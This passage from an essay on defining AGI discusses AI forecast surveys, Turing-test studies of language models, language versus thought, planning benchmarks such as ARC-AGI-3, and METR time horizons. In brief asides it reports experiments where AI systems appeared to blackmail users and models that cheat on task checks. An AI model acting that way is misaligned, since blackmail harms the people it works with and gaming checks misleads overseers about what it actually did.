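The way the question was asked also affected the dates, even though the meaning of "human-level" stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second.

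Combining the survey answers raises the same problem as adding up scores. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that among people who named a number of years for a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. Grace and colleagues avoid such absurd means by averaging the probabilities for each year instead. When Adamczewski pooled the task and occupation questions and used medians, he got 2073. He also found evidence that the earlier date, for tasks, had received far more publicity than the later date, for occupations. His pooled date is useful to anyone who needs one number, but it is a compromise between two questions that respondents may have understood quite differently.

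The surveys are better evidence of how forecasts change than of the dates themselves. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey team has kept its questions almost identical, so new wording can't explain a shift between rounds. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. The two dates were far apart in both rounds, but both moved sharply earlier. The team ran another round in 2024, but its results weren't yet available when the *FAQ* appeared.

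A newer survey used another definition. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about systems that outperform 90th-percentile professionals at up to five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, expected this to happen in 2050. A footnote in the same report defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which can be a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

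By November 2026, some forecasters expected a narrower milestone much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Definitions can't be assumed to explain all of the difference between 2027 and 2050, because the forecasters are different people who had different evidence. A gap can be attributed to how the question was asked only within the Grace survey, which assigned versions of its questions at random. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds two cautions that apply to any wording: surveys may reach too many researchers who are optimistic about the field, and no expert has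 a track record of predicting AGI.

### Should people stop saying "human-level"?

Some writers on AI risk advise dropping the phrase "human-level intelligence" and describing what is meant without it. They argue that the phrase wrongly makes intelligence sound like a single quantity with an important threshold at the human level. Nothing in particular need happen when a machine passes the median person rather than someone slightly slower or quicker, and a machine could be dangerous while it was still a poor composer. The phrase may also make people think of consciousness, because they believe all humans have it. Another proposal would replace AGI with a measure of how fast a system adapts.

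This advice is easiest to follow when the purpose is clear. Lifland and colleagues care about when AI could take over AI research, so they describe that point and don't need a general human level. Their description still compares machines with people, but it specifies which people, what work and what tools, so a reader can disagree with the forecast without first having to ask what it means.

One reply is that "human-level" is useful for rough discussion of systems that are neither clearly below nor clearly above people overall. *A Definition of AGI* argues more strongly that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any attempt to define it has to begin with them. Burnell and colleagues likewise call human capabilities a key reference point, and think a machine with all these capabilities would be a historic and philosophical milestone.

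Human intelligence is the only general intelligence researchers know, which is a good reason to study it but makes it hard to tell which of its features are essential. A naturalist who had seen no birds except penguins might include swimming in the definition of a bird. Researchers face the same difficulty in deciding whether, say, working memory or reaction time belongs in a definition of general intelligence.

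Unlike chimpanzees, people learn to build dams, play the violin and do calculus without having an instinct for any of them. This breadth of learning makes humans an example of generality. A machine might be able to learn as wide a range of things as a person but do all of them somewhat worse. It would then be general without being human-level, and a test that only measured whether it matched people would miss its generality.

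## Is communication part of intelligence or only evidence of it?

A machine that can't follow verbal instructions will fail almost any exam that compares it with people, because the examiner has to explain the tasks. How to interpret that failure depends on how language and intelligence are related. Some people think intelligence requires language, but a crow that solved a hard puzzle would count against this view. Others think that anything that masters language is intelligent, which would be hard to maintain if a fluent speaker couldn't reason. A more modest view is that language is only evidence of intelligence, not part of it. Neither example would refute this view, though the fluent speaker would show that the evidence can mislead.

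### Turing tests of large language models

Turing offered conversation as sufficient evidence of thinking, and for decades no machine convincingly passed his test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave several systems the three-party version. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. One group of participants was 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and another was 158 people recruited online.

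Some models received only a short prompt stating that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others received a "persona" prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, also describes a replication in which 205 new participants had fifteen minutes instead of five.

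| System | Set-up | Length of chat | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona prompt | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona prompt | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Comparison system | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Comparison system | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona prompt | 15 minutes | 59% |
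| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona prompt | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Comparison system | 15 minutes | 17% |

ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, served as a check on the judges. They chose it over a real person in nearly a quarter of the five-minute verdicts. If they had been guessing, they would have chosen it about half the time, so they could evidently recognise a poor imitation, but the result also suggests that many judges were easy to fool.

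A perfect imitation would win half the games, because the judge would have to guess. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so its conversations must have differed from the human ones in some way that the judges noticed and misread. LLaMa won 56%, which was not statistically different from half, so it came closer to being indistinguishable from a person, even though GPT-4.5 won more often.

Jones and Bergen's pass mark is also modern. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man imitates a woman. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the familiar figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, report an earlier two-party experiment in which the judge talked to one partner and decided whether it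 was human. Judges accepted GPT-4 as human 54% of the time and real people only 67% of the time. If passing were required for intelligence, a third of the verdicts on real people would have counted against them.

### What the judges were looking for

Most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to pick as human the partner who made small typing errors, didn't know something, or answered directly without sounding formal, so showing more knowledge could count against a partner. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness", and doubts that these traits are the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

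The persona prompt supports this reading because it roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model any better at mathematics or reasoning. If passing the test were all there is to intelligence, a prompt describing a shy young person would have made GPT-4.5 intelligent. The prompt may plausibly have only brought out a capacity the model already had, as clear instructions can for a person, but then the 36% success rate without a persona is poor evidence that the capacity was missing. Bergen thinks the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take.

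In a later experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as the human players and asked it to write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. The games were in Finnish, which they expected to make imitation harder because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Judges could ask anything and had no time limit. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

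Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Under that rule, passing is easier in a small study. The results are compatible with perfect imitation, but 36 games are too few to rule out that Finnish judges would be right twice as often as wrong in the long run. Their analysis of the judges' reasons is more informative. Judges who relied on style, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. One judged an answer to be human because it was missing a comma and used a word like "gonna". Judges did better when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings, or probed for known weaknesses of LLMs.

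Other experiments show how much the results depend on the set-up. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk aloud, and human judges classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly, so success in text doesn't simply carry over to speech. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) used 1,916 human judges to compare 37 AI systems with people on three language tasks and three visual ones, and found that the gap was narrowing.

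Wellyanto and colleagues made the test harder by asking a model to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that researcher's messages. Friends and colleagues, acting as judges, picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed with a friend also posing as the researcher, they picked the system in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from chance. A larger study could settle how good the imitation is, but imitating a particular person is a less relevant test of general intelligence, because a rather dull sibling might do it better than a brilliant stranger.

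There is evidence, though, that LLMs that are good at imitation tend to be capable in other ways. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), language models tried to pass as one another, and their scores sorted them into much the same broad groups as ordinary benchmarks do, although the game included no benchmark tasks. The same link may not hold for creatures or machines of a different kind.

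### Learning from what happened to someone else

Communication may also matter because it lets one creature learn from another's experience. Park (2020), in *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, makes this the distinguishing feature of human intelligence, and sorts behaviour into three levels:

- **Level 1:** evolution fixes the response, as when an earthworm moves away from the sun.
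- **Level 2:** the individual learns from its own experience, as rats and dogs do.
- **Level 3:** the individual learns from the experience of others, which humans do mainly through language.

The advantage of Level 3 is clear when mistakes are fatal. For example, a rabbit can't learn by trial and error how to behave in front of a lion.

Not every message counts as sharing experience. In one of Park's invented examples, a dolphin reports a shark over the reef and another dolphin stays away. The second dolphin has learned where the shark is, but it already had an instinct to avoid sharks. If it heard instead that a dolphin had felt pain after eating a fish with a shining string, and avoided bait from then on, it would have acquired a new rule from another dolphin's experience. A person who has never seen cola can also acquire a new rule this way, by hearing that it is a black, sparkling drink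 that tasted good.

Park turns this into a definition. An agent has human-level AI if, for every experience it could have, some symbolic description would change its later behaviour in the same way. Taken literally, this definition excludes people, because nobody can ride a bicycle just from being told how, and being burned usually makes people more cautious than a warning does. Park could require only that many experiences have such descriptions, but would then have to decide how many.

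Because nobody could check every possible experience, Park proposed the Language Acquisition Test instead. The agent starts with no language and lives among speakers. If it acquires even part of the language without explicit rewards, it has the capability for human-level AI. Park was building a simulated nursery for such a test, in which a thirsty agent cries and a caregiver brings water and says "Water!" After enough repetitions, the agent might say "Wada" to get a drink.

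The ban on explicit rewards is meant to exclude the kind of training dogs get. A follow-up, *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021), explains that dogs can learn to follow verbal commands from rewards alone. In the cola example, the message includes "it tasted good", so an agent has to understand talk about rewards. Rewarding it for finding the black drink wouldn't teach it that.

However, Park's argument that the test is sufficient doesn't work. Park argues by induction that an agent that can learn one description without relying on earlier language can go on to learn the next, until it has one for any experience. But learning a first word doesn't guarantee the ability to learn the thousandth, or to understand a sentence about somebody else's past. A dog may learn, without being given treats, that "walk" comes before a walk, just as Park's agent learns that "Water!" comes with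 water. By the wording of the theorem, that dog would have the capability for human-level AI.

The test does treat beginners more fairly than Turing's, which a human baby would fail. It also implies that a creature could have human-level capability without language. Park notes that a child raised in a jungle without people would not acquire language, and attributes this to the environment, not to any lack of capability.

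An LLM starts training with no language and acquires one by predicting text, without a caregiver rewarding each word. Park suggests prediction error as a substitute for external rewards, but also requires words to be connected with sensation and action, a connection Park says text-only environments lack. Whether an LLM passes therefore depends more on whether one accepts that requirement than on how well the LLM communicates.

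### Language as a gateway to everything else

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). LLMs are trained only to predict the next word, but people write about everything, so predicting what they write takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, a model has to be able to multiply to correctly complete every problem like "37 × 48 =". Once a model has learned to handle language, a user can ask it to do anything that words can describe. It can also call on other programs where it is weak.

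In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued on this basis that the LLMs of the time were already AGI. They pointed to the range of topics, tasks and languages the models covered, and their ability to handle images and sound as well as text. They especially emphasized in-context learning, in which a model takes on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms" (opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take"), which a chess program can't respond to.

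They admitted that these models invented references and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison is fair within limits, since they were claiming generality rather than a high level of performance. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, rejected their conclusion and compared it to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

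The weak point in the case is its choice of tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim of broad competence covers information tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and whose results they can measure, so it is hardly surprising that a system can reach them through language. It is less clear whether these tasks range widely enough to deserve the word "general". In the Hendrycks exam, GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories, which shows that a system could master written language and still lack an ability that nearly everyone has. A defender can reply that this is a low score in one area of a general system.

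Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also warn against confusing fluency with intelligence. People naturally assume that an articulate answer comes from an intelligent source, an effect the writers name after Chauncey Gardiner, the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously because he looks like someone they should take seriously. So their argument relies on the variety of things a model can do when asked, and good conversation alone wouldn't establish it.

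### Thinking without language

People can lose language and still be able to think. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, cannot put their thoughts into words or understand other people's words. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases in which such people could still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, plan, find their way around and work out what somebody else believed. Musser adds that such people can still play chess and compose music.

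Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. A network of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds when a person understands or produces spoken, written or signed language. It responds little when the same person does arithmetic, works through a logical argument or reads computer code. Those tasks use other areas, some of them nearby, which helps explain why a stroke can damage both language and reasoning.

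People can also have strong language skills despite impaired reasoning. Some people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have an intellectual disability but a nearly typical command of words and grammar. Others have trouble reasoning after a brain injury, yet seem to speak and understand language as well as before. So in humans, fluent language is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kinds of thought that researchers have tested.

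Adults with aphasia had language for decades before losing it, so their cases can't show that thought could have developed without it. Deaf children born to hearing parents are better evidence. Some spend years with little or no exposure to language because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics, relate things to one another and build causal chains. Some of their reasoning develops late, and the lack of language harms many aspects of their cognition, as one would expect when children miss so much of what other people could tell them. They also aren't completely cut off from communication, since they can still watch people and gesture.

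Some linguists reject the idea that language is mainly for communication. Watumull's *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, argues that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. The aphasia cases are hard to explain if "language" means words and grammar, but they don't refute the claim if it means an inner system for building thoughts, which might survive when words are lost. A creature could have language in this second sense and never communicate with anybody, so the claim doesn't support a definition of intelligence based on conversation.

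None of this refutes Agüera y Arcas, who accepts that language is a distinct faculty in people but says that LLMs have no clean separation between language and reasoning. The two sides also mean different things by "language". Fedorenko and colleagues mean the knowledge of words and grammar that a person with aphasia loses. Mastering language in Agüera y Arcas's sense requires predicting what people write, including their sums, legal arguments and chess commentaries, so it involves many of the abilities that aphasia spares. His argument therefore describes a way to build a general system by training it on text. It doesn't show that a general system has to be built that way, or that knowing grammar and vocabulary is enough to produce reasoning.

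Fedorenko and colleagues also agree with part of Park's argument. They call language a powerful tool for passing on cultural knowledge, which would explain why people can build on centuries of other people's discoveries and crows can't. But a means of acquiring knowledge can be very valuable without being part of intelligence, as printing was in Europe.

### Minds that don't share our language

Babies who can't yet talk and many animals, including primates, crows, elephants and octopuses, draw inferences and solve problems, apparently without language. A definition that required human conversation would count none of them as intelligent, nor would it count a person with aphasia who could still do mathematics. A definition that made conversation sufficient could be too lenient, favouring whichever system had absorbed the most human text. This is a form of what Block called chauvinism, and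 it can occur even when the definition doesn't mention brains.

Sociologists have long used imitation games between groups of people to see whether an outsider can pass as a member of a community. Segersven and Henttonen cite research in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis, raised in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Nobody would take this as a measure of their intelligence. In another such game, an LLM knew the facts and slang of rock climbing but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the Turing test measures whether someone can convincingly present themselves as a member of a particular social world. In the San Diego experiments, the undergraduates did slightly better than the people recruited online, possibly because they could ask one another about the campus.

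The best reply in defense of communication is practical, since being able to question a subject makes its intelligence easier to assess. A whale that doesn't solve a puzzle may be unable to, may not have understood what the experimenter wanted, or may not have cared. An examiner can ask a person which it was. Without a shared language, the examiner has to design another experiment, and each one takes effort and guesswork about what the animal can perceive and what it wants. Judging an unfamiliar kind of machine would be at least as hard, since biologists can use evolution to infer some of what a whale needs, and examiners would have no such guide for the machine.

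Intelligence can still be tested without conversation, though doing so is hard. Experimenters use food rewards to study crows and non-verbal instructions to test people with aphasia. Legg and Hutter's formula uses rewards instead of verbal instructions, and a programmer can state a problem for a machine in a formal notation. These methods all need some channel between the examiner and the candidate, but it needn't be a human language. If no channel works, it is reasonable to be less certain about the candidate's intelligence, but not to give it a lower score.

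People can still require language for some purposes. A machine meant to take over a scientist's job has to read papers and explain its results to colleagues, and if it couldn't learn from books, it would have to rediscover most of what they contain. An employer would be right to reject a machine without these abilities, for the same reason that a hospital in Helsinki might turn down an excellent surgeon who spoke no Finnish.

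## Does intelligence require planning and goals of its own?

A machine can understand an instruction but be unable to plan how to carry it out. Arranging a wedding, for example, requires booking the hall before printing the invitations, and finding another hall if the first one floods. Psychologists have long counted this kind of planning as part of intelligence. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted and 52 researchers signed in 1994, describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, planning, reasoning, solving problems and learning from experience. A list like this describes people well, but it doesn't settle whether something that never planned could be intelligent.

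### Intelligence as optimization

Other definitions leave out planning and depend only on results. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser starts from Legg and Hutter's summary, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He calls this ability "optimization power" because it measures how well an agent can shape the world to suit its preferences. If two agents are equally successful but one uses far fewer resources, that one seems more intelligent, so he suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "efficient cross-domain optimization".

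Taken literally, the division gives odd results. Suppose one agent scores 90 for its achievements and uses 100 units of energy, while another scores 9 and uses one unit. The second agent has ten times the ratio, though it achieves a tenth as much. Comparing agents given the same amount of energy would avoid this. Muehlhauser admits his definition is vague and suggests in a footnote that a more precise version could subtract a penalty for resource use and give more weight to goals people care about, such as doing science.

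This definition does not require planning. An earthworm that moves away from the sun gets what it needs without considering any alternative. Planning becomes valuable when an agent faces a situation that neither evolution nor habit has prepared it for, and can't rely on trial and error. Planning is therefore a means to optimization, much as learning is a means to success in Legg and Hutter's definition.

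### What counts as planning?

A functional definition could say that a system plans if it chooses among sequences of actions using a model of their consequences. A conventional chess program meets this definition. It uses the rules to work out the positions that many sequences of moves and replies lead to, rates those positions, and plays the first move of the best sequence.

An ordinary thermostat doesn't plan. It switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, without predicting anything or comparing alternatives. But a more elaborate thermostat could plan. Suppose the owner wants the room at 20°C by seven in the morning, and electricity is cheaper before five. A controller with a model of how fast the room warms and cools could compare heating it early, at the lower price, with heating it just in time. By the definition, this controller plans, though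 few people would call it intelligent. Planning in one narrow domain isn't enough for general intelligence, even if general intelligence requires planning.

The definition also depends on what happens inside the system. Programmers have compiled tables that give the outcome of perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces, and a program can choose its moves by consulting them. It never loses a position that it could have won or drawn, but it doesn't look ahead during the game, because an earlier computation did the searching. Block's look-up machine raised the same difficulty for conversation. An observer could still get good evidence of whether a program looks ahead by changing the rules. If knights could no longer move backwards, a program that searched ahead could use the new rule at once, while the tables would be wrong until somebody recalculated them.

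### The oracle and the plumber

A chess program can plan without choosing its own goals. Its only goal is to win, and its programmers gave it that goal. Chen and colleagues, in their *Nature* comment as quoted on Daily Nous, accept that present-day LLMs also don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user triggers a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. In their view, people tend to confuse intelligence with autonomy because humans have both, but autonomy matters for moral responsibility, not for intelligence.

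The oracle example shows that a system can be intelligent without initiative, but not that it can be intelligent without planning. A general might ask the oracle how to get an army over the mountains before winter, and an accurate answer would be a plan. An oracle that could answer only factual questions would be much less impressive.

Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that a system isn't generally intelligent unless it can apply what it knows in one field to another, set itself new goals when it meets something unfamiliar, and adjust its behaviour to reach them. If so, he says, LLMs aren't generally intelligent and can't become so even in principle. Conner, who describes himself as a novice, doesn't claim to have proved this, but he complains that Chen and colleagues hardly argue against it. Someone who holds the view will deny that the oracle has general intelligence,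 even if it has intelligence of some kind. Conner also points out that Chen and colleagues deny that autonomy is part of intelligence, when they need to answer the claim that general intelligence requires autonomy.

Conner is right that the oracle example assumes what it is supposed to show. The strength of his own suggestion depends on what "new goals" means. Suppose a plumber arrives to mend a boiler, smells gas, opens the windows and gets everyone out of the house. The plumber has formed a new goal in a novel situation, and a machine that went on mending the boiler would lack something important. But the new goal serves an older one, keeping people alive, and forming goals of this kind is part of planning well. An oracle could show the same ability if somebody described the smell and asked what to do next.

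It is harder to see why general intelligence would require a system to form new ultimate goals, meaning goals that don't serve any it already has. People choose few of their own ultimate goals. They don't decide to dislike pain, for example. A mathematician who lost all ambition and worked only on problems colleagues brought in would have less initiative, but could be just as good at mathematics.

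Another commenter on Daily Nous asked whether AI systems had already shown agency in experiments where they appeared to blackmail users. A third replied that the systems had been told to act as conversation partners and had only produced text resembling their training data. That reply is more convincing for a chatbot than for a coding agent, because a coding agent's harness runs some of the model's text as commands. The harness also affects whether a system acts unprompted. A programmer could write a loop that prompts a model every minute for the most useful thing to do and then carries out the answer. This system would start new tasks all day without a user, even though the model inside it would be the same one that responds only to users' messages in a chat window. Conner's claim about LLMs may therefore be true of a model alone but not of the system built around it.

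### ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, the same question about the harness became a practical dispute over a set of computer games that test planning. The foundation's own studio designed the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) to be new to every player. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The games have no instructions, words or numbers, and the designers avoided cultural conventions such as green for "go". The player has to explore, work out what each action does, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The easy first level acts as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

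The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities the games test, alongside exploration, modelling and planning. But the standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to discover what counts as winning, but doesn't have to decide whether to pursue it. The games therefore test whether a system can find the target in an unfamiliar situation, which is part of what Conner asks for, but not whether it can adopt an ultimate goal of its own.

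The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so the scoring favors a system that thinks ahead over one that tries everything. However, very different performances can produce the same total. A system could score about 50% by matching the human baseline on half the games and failing the rest, or by completing every level with 41% more actions than the baseline.

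Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can complete them all. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### Where does the system end?

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, although it had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the trouble to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its moves and brief notes, but it had to work the game out again each turn. The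 harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard set-up, without any provider's special settings, so that comparisons between models are fair.

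ARC Prize has since started to report results under both conditions. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The difference was very large for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its headline scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Those two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare scores along the same row:

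| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model was the same throughout, so how well "Astra" plans depends on whether the name means the trained model alone or the model together with the software that preserves its train of thought. Any functional definition requires a similar choice, because it defines a thing by what it does, and what a thing does depends on what we count as part of it.

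ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. That is a reasonable demand, since good notes are part of good planning, but the human testers never faced the same conditions. A chess player who forgot her plan after every move and had only a few lines of notes to reconstruct it would play much worse. Most people would say she had a memory problem and would hesitate to say she couldn't plan.

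One sensible way to draw the boundary is by where the extra help comes from. Preserved reasoning contains only what the model worked out, so it seems fair to count it as part of the system, but some harnesses contain advice from people who have seen the games. In one game, an earlier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers built using some of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation concluded that such results partly measure the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

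Astra's notes are good evidence that it planned in the functional sense. They recorded where objects were, what each control did, and the changes it intended to make, in order. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, modelled how the guards moved, and checked its predictions against what happened.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But that run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, far more than the human testers, who cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. Whether Astra was more efficient than people therefore depends on which resource we count, as efficiency does in Muehlhauser's definition.

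Astra's score soon stopped being exceptional. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that leaders at Nvidia and OpenAI had greeted Astra as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize declined to call it that, and had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, and a move always has the same effect in the same situation, which is rarely true outside games.

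### Task length as a measure of planning

METR measures something closer to ordinary work, by asking how long a task an AI system can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Estimate how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it.
2. Run the AI system on each task several times and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.
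4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A task's length is a plausible sign of planning because METR excludes tasks that anyone could split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task resembles debugging a complex program, where each repair reveals a new problem and the next step depends on the earlier ones.

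But a system can also complete longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose it must get every step of a task right and succeeds at each with probability 99%. Its chance of finishing falls to one half after about 69 steps. If its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, it reaches that point after about 693 steps, without planning any better. Real systems can notice and repair some mistakes, which does take planning, but we can't tell from the horizon alone how much of an improvement came from better planning and how much from making fewer mistakes.

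METR published its latest results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks than before. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

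The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a forty-hour horizon, that means a range of about 17 to 92 hours.

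Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't add the same difficulty each time, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

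Cheating causes a larger problem. METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. The choice between these figures depends on what the task was. A system that cheats on a check has succeeded if the task was to produce a file that passes the check, but not if the task was to write a working program.

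How well a system plans also depends on where we draw its boundary. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning before answering. That rough estimate comes from different tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the working week, but it suggests that much of Astra's planning happens in the text it writes for itself. People also plan better with pencil and paper, though they can hold more of a long plan in their heads than Astra can.

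METR's standard tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that work inside AI companies is much messier. By his calculation, METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived the METR-style figures from a general index of AI capability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. METR had earlier found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

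The November tests included some of this less definite work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test requires deciding what is worth finding out, which is close to the ability that Conner thinks general intelligence may need. But METR could look for that ability by asking a model to use it. A model that proposed an excellent test would have shown good judgement about goals, even if it had no desire for anyone to run the test and spoke only when asked.

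## Does intelligence require learning, including learning how to learn?

Many people would hesitate to call a machine intelligent if it planned a job well on Monday but repeated all of Monday's mistakes on Tuesday. "Learn" was also the most common word in the definitions that Legg and Hutter took from dictionaries and professional groups. But a requirement to learn could mean several things.

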